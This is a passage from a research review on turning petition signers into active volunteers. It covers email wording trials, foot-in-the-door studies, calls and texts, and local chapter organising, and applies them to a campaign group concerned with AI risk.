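A group that sends new signers a serious request within days must still choose the wording and decide whether to make easier requests first. Campaigns have tested wording on very large lists, but the evidence on the order of requests comes mostly from small psychology experiments, many of them decades old, in which researchers asked people for two favours in a row.

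### Asking supporters to write to their MP

The experiment closest to an AI group's situation comes from People's Vote, which campaigned in Britain for a second referendum on leaving the European Union. In *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues describe how the campaign tested its emails in summer 2019. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand, so they couldn't just report whichever comparison turned out well. One of them, Denise Baron, was working for the campaign at the time.

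The experiment included 119,362 supporters who had verified email addresses and hadn't yet used the campaign's online tool for writing to MPs. The campaign included only supporters whose MPs hadn't voted for a second referendum, because it saw little to gain from lobbying MPs who already agreed with it. It split these supporters at random into five groups of about 23,870.

The control group received no email. The other four groups received a short appeal that mentioned that more than a million people had marched for a People's Vote and ended with "Will you email your MP today?" Some versions added that the recipient's own MP hadn't backed a second referendum in the last debate on it. Others warned that Parliament would soon close for the summer and would return only 59 days before Britain's departure.

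| What supporters received | People assigned | Wrote within seven days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No email | 23,873 | 29 | 0.12% |
| Short appeal | 23,871 | 836 | 3.50% |
| Appeal with the MP's position | 23,873 | 841 | 3.52% |
| Appeal with the deadline | 23,871 | 873 | 3.66% |
| Appeal with both | 23,872 | 823 | 3.45% |

In the four emailed groups, 3.5% of people wrote to their MP through the tool within a week, and 94% of them did so in the first three days. The paper puts the gain at 3,344 messages, which is the emailed groups' 3,373 minus the control group's 29. But the emailed groups together were four times as large as the control group, so about 116 people in them would probably have written anyway. That makes the gain closer to 3,260, or about nine messages for each of the 346 MPs.

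Some of these people might otherwise have contacted their MP by another route. The researchers saw no drop in daily traffic on WriteToThem, a popular independent website for contacting MPs, but they couldn't see letters or emails people sent directly. Even when they assumed the campaign's emails had displaced twice as many messages as WriteToThem carried all week, the effect remained clear.

The response rate was about two and a half times M+R's 1.4% for a typical advocacy email. Brexit dominated British politics that summer, and everyone on the list had opted in to emails from a campaign about it. An AI group should probably plan on a rate closer to M+R's, at least until Parliament is about to vote on an AI bill.

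Neither addition helped. Across all the groups that learned their MP's position, the response rate was about 0.1 percentage points lower than among people who didn't. Because the groups were so large, the true effect probably lies between a fall of 0.3 points and a rise of 0.1. The deadline's effect probably lies between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.3. Baron, Foos and colleagues conclude in *How non-partisan campaigns can rally the troops* that being asked mattered more than how the campaign asked.

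The line about the MP's position was new information to some people. In the British Election Study, a large national survey, 36% of respondents said they didn't know where their MP stood on Brexit. Among people in Conservative seats who thought they knew, only 33% were right.

Donors, who made up about a quarter of the sample, were more likely to write if the email told them that their MP disagreed with them, while other supporters were, if anything, slightly less likely to. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but the result for donors held up after they corrected for multiple comparisons. An AI group could reasonably test mentioning the MP's opposition in emails to donors and volunteers and leaving it out for people who have only signed a petition.

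The emails also had a larger effect in constituencies with more support for Brexit, where the campaign's supporters were more likely to be in the minority. That is mildly encouraging for an AI group whose signers may know nobody nearby who shares their worry.

The experiment covers one email and one week. It can't show whether people who wrote to their MP became more willing to do something else, or whether the messages influenced any MPs.

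### Private messages and public posts

Posting a request on social media may not be a good substitute for sending it to people directly. *When Treatments are Tweets* (Coppock, Guess and Ternovski, 2015) reports two experiments with the League of Conservation Voters, an American environmental group. The League posted a petition publicly on Twitter and also sent some of its followers a private message about it. The private messages clearly increased signing, while nobody assigned only the public post signed.

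Many followers presumably missed the public post among everything else in their feeds. Twitter also emailed people by default when they received a private message, so the private request reached them twice.

In its private messages, the League addressed some people as followers and others as "organizers", hoping that the second title would make people do more. Coppock and colleagues found no evidence that the title affected signing, and people addressed as followers were more likely to pass the link on. Calling people organisers on the day they sign an AI risk petition is therefore unlikely to make them start organising.

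The League also encouraged randomly chosen signers to share the link with their followers. This led to more signatures in one experiment but not the other, so an AI group has little reason to put sharing ahead of writing to an MP.

### Negative and positive wording

For *Making activists out of environmentalists*, Michelson and DeMora (2021) worked with the Washington Environmental Council, an advocacy group in Washington State that wanted its supporters to move on to more demanding kinds of participation. The council ran a series of A/B tests, sending different versions of a message to random parts of its list and comparing the responses. Messages that presented a policy as stopping something bad, such as "stop dirty energy", consistently did better than messages that presented it as promoting something good, such as "promote clean energy".

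By contrast, *Do Negatively Framed Messages Motivate Political Participation?* reports scant evidence from four field experiments that negative wording produced more action. At least two of the experiments concerned environmental policies. Three used patch-through calls, in which a campaigner phones someone, explains an issue, and offers to connect them to an elected official immediately. LSE's *New evidence suggests that going negative does not motivate political action* (2019) describes how an advocacy organisation randomly assigned households to hear about a proposed policy in negative or positive terms before offering to connect them to the governor's office.

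These results may differ because of the medium. An email has to get someone's attention before it can persuade them to do anything, and a threat may be good at that. A person who has answered the phone is already listening. The University of Michigan's *Negative sentiment in environmental advocacy emails boosts engagement* (2024) describes a study of 2,724 email campaigns that the Environmental Defense Fund sent between 2011 and 2020. Recipients opened the negative emails more often and were more likely to click their links, which is consistent with this explanation.

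However, the Fund didn't choose the tone of those emails at random. It may have sent gloomier ones when the news was bad, which is when supporters would have been paying most attention. Clicking a link is also only the first step in writing to an official. The Washington tests are better evidence for an email campaign because they were randomised, but they covered only one organisation's supporters, so another group may not see the same advantage with its own list.

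It's even less clear how an AI group should apply the result. "Stop dirty energy" is negative because it names something to oppose, but it isn't especially frightening. AI groups already ask people to oppose superintelligence, which is similar to the wording that won in Washington, and they often say it could kill everyone. So the tests give them no reason to make their emails more alarming, and more alarm could backfire with signers who already doubt that one letter can make a difference.

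A more useful test for an AI group would keep the description of the danger the same and change only the request. Half the list could receive "Tell your MP to stop the race to superintelligence" and the other half "Tell your MP to keep AI under human control". If 1.4% of people usually respond, the group would need roughly 7,300 people per version to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 2%. A smaller group would learn more by asking a few signers which version they would be comfortable sending.

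### The foot in the door

Research on the foot-in-the-door technique has used petitions from the beginning. In one of Freedman and Fraser's 1966 experiments, researchers asked some Californian householders to sign a petition or display a small sign. About two weeks later, a different person asked them to put a large road-safety sign in their front garden. These householders agreed more often than those who had received no earlier request.

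The textbook publisher Macmillan Learning notes that Freedman and Fraser counted people in this experiment whether or not they had agreed to the small request, even though the technique is supposed to work by getting people to agree. This makes the experiment an awkward test of the theory but a good model for a campaign, which should also count everyone it contacts.

Later researchers haven't matched the size of the original effect. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* describes attempts to repeat the original study in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013 it had no statistically significant effect in either country, and people had become less willing to agree to requests in general.

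*Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a 1984 meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.17 between using the technique and getting agreement, even under the best conditions. If half the people in an experiment agreed to the larger request, that correlation would mean about 58% agreeing after a small request and 42% without one. In 2024, Ferguson and colleagues found an average effect for requests to help that is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.21. They couldn't rule out that unpublished failures had inflated it, although one of their corrections for missing studies made it slightly larger.

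On a standard conversion, a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to an increase from 2% to about 3.7% in agreement with a request that few people grant. That would nearly double a group's number of volunteers, but an AI group can't expect the same gain from adding steps to its engagement ladder. The experiments compare people who received a small request with people who didn't. Petition signers have already agreed to a small request, so any benefit from signing is already present when the group asks them to volunteer. To justify a ladder of several steps, the group would need evidence that a second and third small request also help, which these experiments don't provide.

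### How an email weeks later differs

An email sent three weeks after someone signs a petition would differ from the follow-up requests in most foot-in-the-door experiments in its timing, its sender and how much it asks for.

Ferguson and colleagues included only studies that measured both acts in the same session, because anything people did in between might have affected the result. Their average therefore can't show whether the effect lasts for weeks. The 1984 meta-analysis found that the delay between requests made no difference to how well the technique worked, and the 1966 experiment is encouraging because it left about two weeks between them. But an online petition is easier to forget than a stranger's visit to the house, and someone who signed one may barely remember it after three weeks.

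Waiting before making a larger request can work better than making it immediately. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) followed a small request with a larger one, either immediately or two days later, and from either the same person or a different one. When the same person asked immediately, people were less likely to agree to the larger request than a control group that never received the small one. In every other condition, they were more likely to agree than the control group.

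The situation is similar when a confirmation page asks Ruth to volunteer seconds after she signs, because the same group is making both requests. She would feel less pressure from a web page than from a person, so the effect may well be weaker. But the group could reasonably use the page to thank her and save its larger request for an email two days later. It would lose little by waiting if the worry proved unfounded.

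A small first request can make people more likely to agree to a second, even when the second comes from a different organisation. *To comply or not comply* (1975) tested this by making a small request, a large one or none, then asking people to answer 30 questions for a different public service organisation. Of those who had received the small request, 51.9% agreed, compared with 33.3% of those who had received no earlier request. An AI group might therefore benefit a little from signatures people gave to another campaign, if it has permission to contact them.

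Only 21.9% agreed after a large first request. The researchers explained this by saying that people who turn down a request come to see themselves as people who don't help. This supports the gradual approach. If Ruth refuses to volunteer on her second day, she might then be less willing to write to her MP than if nobody had asked her to volunteer.

Fundraisers sometimes do the opposite. In the door-in-the-face technique, they make a large request that they expect people to refuse, then a smaller one that seems modest by comparison. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* found that the technique had a correlation of 0.14 with people saying yes, but only 0.08 with people doing what they were asked. According to the 1984 meta-analysis, the technique works only when the smaller request follows quickly. A campaign could do that on a phone call by asking Ruth to run a group and,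 when she declines, inviting her to a meeting. It would be harder by email, because most people who don't want to do something don't reply.

Leading a local group can also take five to ten hours every week, far more than the requests common in these studies. Answering 30 questions takes a few minutes, and giving blood takes perhaps an hour. No experiment described here shows that a small favour makes people more willing to take on that much work. The experiments better support following a signature with a request to write to an MP.

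Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, argues that the technique sets off several psychological processes at once and that its success depends on how they combine, which could explain these mixed results. For example, people may want to be consistent, but they may also resist when they feel pressured. A sequence of friendly emails could set off either reaction, and the group sending them can't tell which from theory alone.

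### From postcards to phone calls

Experiments on moving existing volunteers to more demanding tasks are rarer. Sister District's *The ladder of engagement* (2021) describes what the organisation believed was the first. Sister District is an American progressive group whose volunteers write postcards to voters, phone them and knock on their doors. It believed phoning and canvassing did more good than postcards, but many of its volunteers preferred postcards.

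A local team held postcard-writing events on two consecutive nights in August 2019. On the second night, the team showed volunteers a video explaining that phoning and canvassing were more effective, and emailed it to them the next day. Sister District then used sign-in forms to track 32 people from the two events who had never done anything more demanding than donating or writing postcards.

By the November election, two of the 32 had come back for another event, and both had written more postcards. Nobody had moved on to phoning or canvassing. The people who saw the video attended slightly fewer later events than the others, but a difference that size could easily have been due to chance.

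Sister District rightly warned against drawing conclusions from such a small pilot. If 32 postcard writers attend and none becomes a phone volunteer, the true rate could still be as high as about 9%. A programme with that rate would be very successful, so the pilot can't show whether the video was useless or excellent. The pilot also compared two evenings rather than randomly assigning each person, so differences between the two groups could have affected the result.

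The pilot still suggests something to avoid. The video told volunteers that the activity they had just spent an evening on wasn't very effective, but it didn't give them a chance to try phoning with someone beside them. Some may have preferred postcards because they dreaded talking to strangers. Sister District asked about social anxiety and found no clear connection with who came back, but only two people returned, so the pilot was unlikely to detect one. A team trying this again could end the event with ten minutes of phoning in pairs.

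### A trial of email order

There doesn't seem to be a published trial from 2025 or 2026 that randomised the order, timing or frequency of emails to petition signers. An AI risk group could run its own fairly cheaply, because software would automate most of the work.

Suppose the group wants to know whether to invite new signers to volunteer straight away or build up to it. When people sign and agree to further emails, the group's software randomly assigns each of them to one of two sequences of four emails, sent 2, 9, 23 and 37 days after they sign.

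In the immediate sequence, every email invites the signer to a volunteer call, with slightly different wording each time. In the gradual sequence, the first email asks her to reply with a sentence about why she signed. The second asks her to write to her MP, the third invites her to an online talk, and the fourth to a volunteer call. Both halves receive the same number of emails on the same days, so the group won't mistake the effect of more emails for the effect of their order. After day 37, everyone receives the same newsletter.

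The group then needs a measure of success that doesn't favour either sequence. If it counted every action, the gradual sequence would probably score higher because it asks for easier things. A fairer measure is the share of signers who attend a meeting or finish a volunteer task in the sixth month after signing. It also excludes people who join one call in the first week and never return.

That measure would miss signers who become constituents but never volunteer. Six months after each signature, the group could email everyone an identical request to write to their MP, and count how many do so within seven days. The People's Vote results suggest that nearly all the responses would arrive by then. The group should report this count separately.

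For both measures, the group must divide by everyone it assigned to a sequence, including people who unsubscribed after the first email.

The number of signers needed depends on how small a difference the group wants to detect. Suppose it expects 2% of people to be active after one sequence and wants to notice if the other produces 3%. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of people needed in each half is then approximately:

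n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97] ÷ (0.03 − 0.02)²

n = 7.84 × 0.0487 ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 3,820

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The terms in square brackets measure how much chance variation to expect, and the last term is the square of the difference the group wants to detect. The whole trial needs about 7,640 people.

The test needs this many people to detect a difference of one percentage point because, at these rates, the group would be comparing only about 76 active people with about 115. Smaller differences require much larger samples. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.5% takes about 13,800 people in each half, while a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140.

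A group that gains 1,000 new signers a month would need almost eight months to enrol enough people, and another six to see what the last of them did. Groups with fewer signers could run the same trial together and combine the results. Many existing mailing lists are also large enough. For example, the advocacy group CCC sends its requests for action to about 12,000 subscribers, according to the behavioural science non-profit ideas42 (2022). But results from an existing list might not apply to new signers, who may respond differently from people who joined years ago.

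The group should write down its measures and end date before the trial starts. If it checks the results every week and stops as soon as one sequence is ahead, it will often pick a winner even when the two are equally good. It should also make sure it has enough people to hold the volunteer calls. If 5% of the immediate half accept the first invitation, the group will need to hold about 190 calls over the enrolment period. If half of those people had to wait a month for a call, the results would reflect the group's staffing as much as its emails.

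An organization with plenty of signers should also send only the newsletter to a third set of 3,820, to test whether either sequence works better than the newsletter alone.

The trial might not find a clear winner. Suppose 92 people are active after the immediate sequence and 99 after the gradual one. The gradual sequence could then plausibly be from half a percentage point worse to almost one point better. The group might as well choose whichever is easier to run, probably the immediate sequence, since it needs no online talk.

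## Experiments on personal contact and social ties

The email experiments mostly changed what a campaign wrote to thousands of strangers. Other researchers have tested whether people do more when a request reflects what they have said or done before, when someone phones them, or when people they know take part. Some of these studies found much larger effects than changes in wording usually produce, but many of the studies were small.

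### What a relational context is

Hahrie Han, who distinguishes mobilizing from organizing, argues that people are more willing to act for a group if they expect a social relationship with it. In an interview with Good Authority, a political science website, she contrasts friendship with her relationship with her mechanic. Once he has fixed the car and she has paid, neither owes the other anything. Friendships are more open-ended, because friends respond to each other's needs without expecting something in return each time.

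A petition is usually a one-time exchange in which a group asks for a signature and the signer provides it. In what Han calls a relational context, the signer would have some reason to think that the group had noticed them in particular and would still be interested in them after they signed. A group can encourage that expectation by responding to people's own goals, referring to a shared past and a likely future, or inviting people to talk about themselves. *The Organizational Roots of Political Activism* (Han, 2016) reports a field experiment on each of these approaches.

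### Han's three experiments

Han worked with an American organisation that campaigned for healthcare reform and had 3,750 members, according to Magee (2020) in *Experiments in Advocacy*. Its standard appeal included the phrase "our patients", so many members were presumably doctors or nurses.

In the first experiment, the organisation emailed its members asking them to sign a pledge supporting reform. The control group received the standard appeal, which urged them not to waste a rare chance to change how they cared for patients. A second group's email had an extra paragraph thanking them for having shared their thoughts in the past and telling them that signing "gives you the chance to stand up for your values". A third group's email also repeated the recipient's own words from an earlier survey. According to Magee, 3.7% of the control group signed, compared with 8.9% of the second group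 and 11.0% of the third.

Magee gives no margins of error. If Han split the members equally, each group had 1,250 people, and the second group's gain over the control was about five percentage points, give or take two. Quoting people's own words added about two more points, give or take slightly more than two, so that further gain may have been luck. An AI group could probably get most of the benefit by mentioning something the signer had already done. But the extra paragraph also made the email longer and appealed to people's values, so mentioning the shared past may not account for the whole gain.

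The second experiment asked new members to recruit three other people to a petition. Some received a standard email, and others received a similar one mentioning that they had just joined. Commons Library's *Hahrie Han on How Relationships Improve Mobilisation* reports that the second group was three times more likely to recruit others. It doesn't give the underlying rates, so the number of extra recruiters is unclear. A rise from 1% to 3% would add 20 recruiters per 1,000 new members, while a rise from 10% to 30% would add 200.

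In the third experiment, callers phoned people who had attended an event and invited them to another. They first asked some of these people what they thought of the last event, what it had accomplished for them, and how the organisation could improve. Both summaries report that this longer conversation raised attendance, but their figures differ. Commons Library gives 42% after the longer conversation and 12.5% after the ordinary invitation, while Magee gives 11.0% and 1.4%.

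One summary may have counted everyone on the call list and the other only the people who answered, but this is unlikely to fully explain the difference, because callers would have had to reach about 26% of one group and only 11% of the other. Neither summary gives the number of people called. It's reasonable to conclude that the conversation helped, but neither pair of figures is reliable enough for a group to use in planning its meetings.

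In an earlier experiment, from 2009, Han tested whether an appeal works better when the person asking reveals something about herself. Four research assistants stopped 166 pedestrians and asked them to support an environmental cause. When the assistants described playing beside a lake as children, 68% of people donated, compared with 49% of those who heard only facts about pollution. With so few people, the true gain could be anywhere from about 4 to 34 percentage points. The assistants also knew which version they were giving, and they may have been friendlier when telling the story.

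These outcomes were a signature, some recruits, attendance at one more event and a donation on the street. They don't show that anyone was still active a year later. The Commons Library's reviewer, an organiser, found Han's paper "a bit smutty" because groups could use its methods as tricks to raise response rates without building relationships.

That risk is greatest with email, because software can insert Ruth's own words into a message without anyone at the group reading them. If she writes back and nobody answers, she will learn that the group wasn't very interested. A phone call asking what she thought of the meeting is harder to fake, because the caller has to listen to her answer.

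Han, Baggetta and Oser later urged researchers to study organizing separately from mobilizing and compare the two. By their definitions, Han's email experiments are closer to mobilizing, because Han found better ways to get existing members to take one action but didn't test whether those members became more capable of leading.

### Calls, texts and thanks

Sister District, the American group that tried to move its postcard writers on to phoning, has also tested ways of getting volunteers to events. *Volunteer Engagement Results* (Goldstein and Roman) describes a trial in autumn 2018 with 1,220 volunteers and seven events. Everyone received an emailed invitation. The researchers then randomly assigned volunteers to receive nothing more, a text, a call with a voicemail if they didn't answer, or a call with a text if they didn't answer.

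For every 1,000 volunteers, about 13 attended after the email alone, 33 after either kind of call and 44 after the text. If the groups were equal in size, that is roughly four, ten and 13 people per group. Only the text had a statistically significant effect on attendance compared with email alone. Calls may well have helped too, but the trial was too small to show it, and Goldstein and Roman say it should be repeated before anyone relies on the results.

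In their second trial, Goldstein and Roman contacted volunteers who had already accepted an invitation. They report that confirming personally raised attendance by 51% compared with confirming by email, although this trial was also too small. In April 2021, Sister District Action Network, the group's research arm, tried adding a personal text to the automated one from its event software. The extra text made no difference. An AI group that already sends automatic text reminders probably doesn't need its volunteers to send personal ones too.

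Local governments have also tried phone calls. In *Invitation Phone Calls Increase Attendance at Civic Meetings*, Hock, Anderson and Potoski (2013) randomly selected 108 people to receive a call inviting them to a public meeting. Nine of them (8.3%) came, compared with eight of the 169 people in the control group (4.7%). The paper reports the increase as significant, but on a simple comparison, chance could easily produce a gap this size, so its estimate of $20 for each extra attendee is very uncertain.

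The largest experiment on phone calls found no effect. For *Do Thank-You Calls Increase Charitable Giving?*, Samek and Longfield worked with American public television stations and a national non-profit, which randomly chose which of 500,000 new donors to call and thank. Donors who received calls were no more likely to give in the following year. Fundraising professionals had predicted that the calls would raise the number who gave again by 80%. According to the USC Schaeffer Center, some people who made predictions could win up to $100 for accuracy.

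The thank-you calls may have failed where Han's succeeded because they only thanked people, while Han's callers asked questions and then invited people to something specific. The outcomes also differed, since donors had to give again up to a year later, whereas Han's members had to come to one more event. Either way, the fundraisers' mistake should make campaigners less confident about calls that seem obviously worthwhile, including the onboarding calls PauseAI offers new volunteers. A caller who thanks Ruth for signing should at least invite her to something.

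### What it costs to gain an active person

The comparison of emails, texts and calls below uses Sister District's attendance rates. It assumes that writing, checking and sending an email takes four hours, however long the list is, and that a text takes one minute and a call three, including calls that nobody answers. It also assumes that one in five extra attendees is still active six months later, the same invented rate as in the earlier example of 100,000 signers.

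Sister District contacted existing volunteers, who are keener than most petition signers. The table's estimates for signers are based on the assumptions that an email brings two people per 1,000 to an event and that texts and calls raise attendance by the same proportion as in the trial.

| Contact with 1,000 people | Total time | Extra attendees, volunteers | Hours per extra active volunteer | Extra attendees, signers | Hours per extra active signer |
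|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 4 hours | 13 | 1.5 | 2 | 10 |
| Text after the email | 17 hours | 31 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 17 |
| Call after the email | 50 hours | 20 | 12.5 | 3.1 | 80 |

For example, calling 1,000 volunteers takes 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours. Of the 33 who attend, 13 would have come after the email alone, so the calls add 20 attendees, or one for every 50 calls. Four of those 20 stay active, so gaining each active volunteer takes 12.5 hours of calling. Goldstein and Roman summarize the result as one attendee for every 31 calls, but that includes the people who would have come anyway.

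Among signers, calls have the same relative effect but cost more than six times as much per active person, because very few signers attend without a call. More than doubling attendance is therefore not enough to justify calling a whole petition list.

The email figures somewhat overstate the effect of email, because every group in the trial received email and some of the 13 might have heard about the event elsewhere. The call figures could be too high or too low. Because the groups were so small, the trial is consistent with calls producing 44 extra attendees per 1,000 volunteers or none at all. The table also assumes that people who come after a call stay as long as everyone else. If a friendly caller doubled the share who stayed, calls would cost half as much per person who stayed.

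Email takes even less time per extra active person on a large list, about one hour if the same message goes to 10,000 signers. Repeat emails would bring in fewer new people, though, so the group should email everyone first and then decide whether calls are the best use of its remaining hours.

Calls might be worth the cost. If callers' time is worth $20 an hour, each extra active person costs about $1,600 to gain by calling signers and about $250 by calling existing volunteers. In the earlier example, gaining one by advertising for more signers cost $2,810. Many signers won't have given a phone number, so the group may have to email them first to ask who would like a call.

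The campaign would probably do best to call people who have already written to their MP or attended an event. Han's third experiment supports this, because everyone in it had been to an event before. If her longer conversation added seven minutes to each call, the organisation would have spent about 73 extra minutes per additional attendee by Magee's lower figures, or about 24 by the Commons Library's. So when a signer goes to a talk, somebody should ring them that week to ask what they thought of it, then invite them to the next one.

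Callers with a short list should also let the phone ring. Sister District Action Network's *Compiled Volunteer and Voter Engagement Results* describes a 2022 study of calls to voters in which volunteers who hung up after three rings called more numbers than those who waited longer, but had almost exactly as many calls answered. Using up extra numbers matters more for a Leeds group with 60 of them than for a national campaign with millions of voters to call.

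### A protest in Hong Kong and the one a year later

Most of these trials measured attendance at a single event. *Persistent Political Engagement* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2021) tested whether getting people to one protest made them more likely to attend another a year later without being paid.

People in Hong Kong marched for democratic rights every 1 July, the anniversary of the city's 1997 handover to China. Before the 2017 march, the researchers surveyed undergraduates at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They offered about 45% of the students, chosen at random, HK$350 (about US$45) to spend five minutes at the march collecting information about crowd size. They avoided paying for attendance itself because that might have attracted people unlike ordinary protesters.

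Another 20% of the students got a similar offer to report on crowding at metro stations the following weekend. They marched at about the same rate as students who got no offer, so receiving money alone didn't make people more political. The researchers combined these two groups into one comparison group.

The analysis covers 849 students. About 1% of the comparison group said they had marched in 2017, and the offer raised that share by 11 percentage points. In 2018, when there was no payment, 2.5% of the comparison group marched. The rate was five points higher among students who had received the offer the year before, with a margin of error of about three points.

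Nearly half of the students whom the payment brought to the first march therefore seem to have come back. In the researchers' yearly surveys, between 24% and 43% of students who attended one July march attended the next, so students who needed a payment the first time seem to have returned at least as often. This is good evidence for the development account because the researchers randomly chose who got the offer, so self-selection can't explain the difference.

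The researchers also divided the students into 98 groups, mostly by subject and year of study, and varied the share of each group that got the offer. This let them see whether it mattered how many of a student's classmates went too.

| Share of the student's group offered payment | Effect of the offer on attendance in 2017 | Effect in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| About 1% | +13 points | −3 points |
| 50% | +11 points | +3 points |
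| 75% | +11 points | +8 points |

In the first year, the offer worked about equally well whatever classmates did. A year later, the effect persisted only among students in groups where at least half had received the offer.

Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that attending the first march together, rather than following existing friends, explains why more paid students in the heavily paid groups marched in 2018. The offer hadn't worked better in those groups in 2017, and unpaid students in them didn't march more in 2018. Paid students with many paid classmates were more likely to report new or stronger friendships with politically active people. They were also much more likely to carry out their plans. In the 75% groups, over 40% of the paid students who planned to march in 2018 did so, by far the highest share. Friends can tell each other where to meet, and it's awkward to drop out when someone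 is waiting for you. The researchers found no convincing evidence that changes in students' political views explained the result, though those estimates were imprecise.

The finding about classmates is less certain than the overall effect. Each of the roughly 20 groups in the 1% category had at most one paid student, so the first row of the table describes about 20 students or fewer. If one or two more of them had marched in 2018, the small fall would have disappeared. The gap between the 50% and 75% groups could also be chance. Attendance rose more in the 75% groups, but friendships rose, if anything, more in the 50% groups. The survey asked about friendships only after the 2018 march, so some friendships may have begun at the march.

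Even so, an AI group could easily apply the idea by inviting signers from the same place to the same event. For example, it could invite Ruth and five other signers in Leeds to one talk and suggest that they eat together beforehand, instead of inviting them to different events over the year. University groups are the closest match to the experiment, because classmates will keep seeing each other whether or not the group arranges anything. Strangers from across Leeds might not meet again until the next event, so somebody would need to start a group chat or organise a second meal. The experiment also can't show that friendships would keep people running a local group, which is much more work than marching once a year.

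### Friends and strangers

Having friends at a protest may encourage people to go, but hearing that thousands of strangers will be there can discourage them. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2017) asked Hong Kong students how many people they expected at an upcoming protest, then changed some students' expectations. Students who came to expect a bigger turnout became less likely to go, as Bursztyn and colleagues explain when they compare the two experiments. *Political Activists as Free-Riders* (Hager, Hensel and colleagues, 2020) reports that some party activists similarly leave the work to others when enough people are doing it.

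An AI group that tells Ruth "50,000 people have already written to their MPs" may therefore give her a reason not to bother. Other people on the same list may gain confidence from seeing how many others agree, as Carpenter suggests, so the group should test the line before using it widely. It would be safer to tell Ruth that two people who live near her are going to the talk and would like to meet her, if they have agreed to that.

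It would be better still if one of Ruth's friends invited her, but few experiments have tested this. Boulianne (2025) compared requests to join a boycott from a friend and from an organisation in several countries. The study measured whether people said they were willing to take part, which is much easier than taking part. In 2018, Sister District Action Network tested whether people were more likely to vote if a friend tagged them in a Facebook post, and found no statistically significant effect. But a tag is a weak invitation, so this result may not tell us much about what happens when a friend offers Ruth a lift.

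The same organisation surveyed its members in January 2019 and found that those who felt closer to their team volunteered more, while age, gender and race made no significant difference. People who volunteer often have more chances to make friends, so the survey can't show which came first. The Hong Kong experiment is better evidence that shared activity and new friendships lead to more activity.

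## Comparisons of strong and weak local groups

The Hong Kong experiment suggests that people are more likely to come back if they took part together. A local chapter can give its members that company all year, and some chapters do it far better than others. Researchers have mostly studied this by comparing existing chapters, because they can rarely randomize how a chapter runs. These comparisons cover things the experiments left out, such as how a group divides its work, but they are weaker evidence of cause and effect.

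### Han's matched chapters

For her 2014 book, Hahrie Han spent two years comparing local chapters of two American associations. She told Good Authority that she had agreed to keep their identities confidential, so she gave both invented names. People for the Environment campaigned on environmental issues, and the National Association of Doctors tried to get doctors and medical students to push for health reform.

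Han chose six chapters from each association and matched them in pairs, according to *What can EA community builders learn from citizen groups*, a summary that quotes Han's book at length. The two chapters in a pair worked on similar issues in similar places and recruited similar people, but one had more engaged members. An AI group could compare chapters in Leeds and Sheffield this way if one had 30 regulars and the other four. The national organisation's name and message couldn't explain the gap, because both chapters would share them.

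Han interviewed chapter leaders and watched some of their events. At one event, volunteers gathered in the evening to phone other activists. They spent the first 15 to 30 minutes chatting over snacks they had brought, and one man who finished his calls early stayed to keep his friends company.

The sharpest difference between strong and weak chapters was in events that mixed politics with socialising, such as dinners, happy hours and bike rides. In People for the Environment, leaders of all three high-engagement chapters mentioned holding them, and leaders of the three low-engagement chapters didn't. But there were only three pairs of chapters, and if one chapter in each pair, chosen at random, held such events, it would be the stronger one in all three pairs one time in eight. Han compared many kinds of activity, so luck could easily have produced one or two patterns this clear. She also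 relied on what leaders happened to mention, which wasn't a full record of what their chapters did.

The weaker chapters relied more on work that people could do alone. In one, an expert volunteer worked alone, writing research reports for decision-makers. When Han asked leaders of weaker chapters how they involved activists, they suggested writing for the newsletter, posting on Facebook or maintaining the website. Every chapter sent its members online alerts, so having them can't explain why some chapters did better.

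### Lone wolves, mobilizers and organizers

Han describes three approaches to running a chapter. Suppose three Leeds activists, one using each approach, have just held a talk about an AI bill, and 30 people came.

Lone wolves try to gain influence through information. Brian Martin's *Building activism* describes them as people who study an issue thoroughly, write submissions and lobby politicians personally. They do most of the work themselves and have little reason to recruit anyone. After a talk, a lone wolf might use the audience's best questions to improve a briefing for an MP. Martin thinks this approach is usually not very effective, partly because few people stay committed on their own.

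In a mobilizer's chapter, the staff or a few core members plan everything and give volunteers easy tasks. They recruit by emailing or calling everyone they can. A member of one weaker chapter told Han that a staff member gives activists jobs and "tells them what to do so that it's easy for them". After the talk, the mobilizer would probably email all 30 people a link for writing to their MP.

An organizer looks among those 30 people for a few who might become leaders. Stepick, Rule and colleagues (2015) collected responses to Han's book, one of which retells the story of Dale, a doctor who volunteered at a phone bank. Leaders then asked him to run one and taught him how. After the Leeds talk, the organizer would ring people about it, then invite one of them to plan the next talk with some help. According to the Commons Library, organizers also discuss with volunteers how a job went and support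 them emotionally, whereas mobilizers coach them only in practical skills.

Few chapters fit one type exactly. The strongest chapters in Han's study both mobilized and organized. Emails and public events brought in new people, and organizing turned some of them into leaders who could recruit for the next event. Han's *How Do Effective Associations Spur Citizen Engagement* (2013) compares this to having both a net and an engine. The weaker associations kept trying to reach more people but did little to develop the people they reached.

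An AI group with a long petition list can reach more of its signers by training members to call them, and this helps most when the new leaders stay. Suppose Ruth can call 20 people a month for her chapter. If she gives up a month of calls to train four other members, and each then makes as many calls as she does, the chapter can call 100 people a month. But if all four quit after two weeks, they'll have made about 40 calls between them, only about 20 more than Ruth would have made in the month she spent training them.

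### The Sierra Club's local groups

The Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, had about 750,000 members, 62 chapters and 343 smaller local groups in 2003. *Leadership, Membership, and Voice* (Andrews, Ganz and colleagues, 2010) investigated why some of those local groups worked better than others. Han was one of the researchers, so the study isn't a fully independent check on her book.

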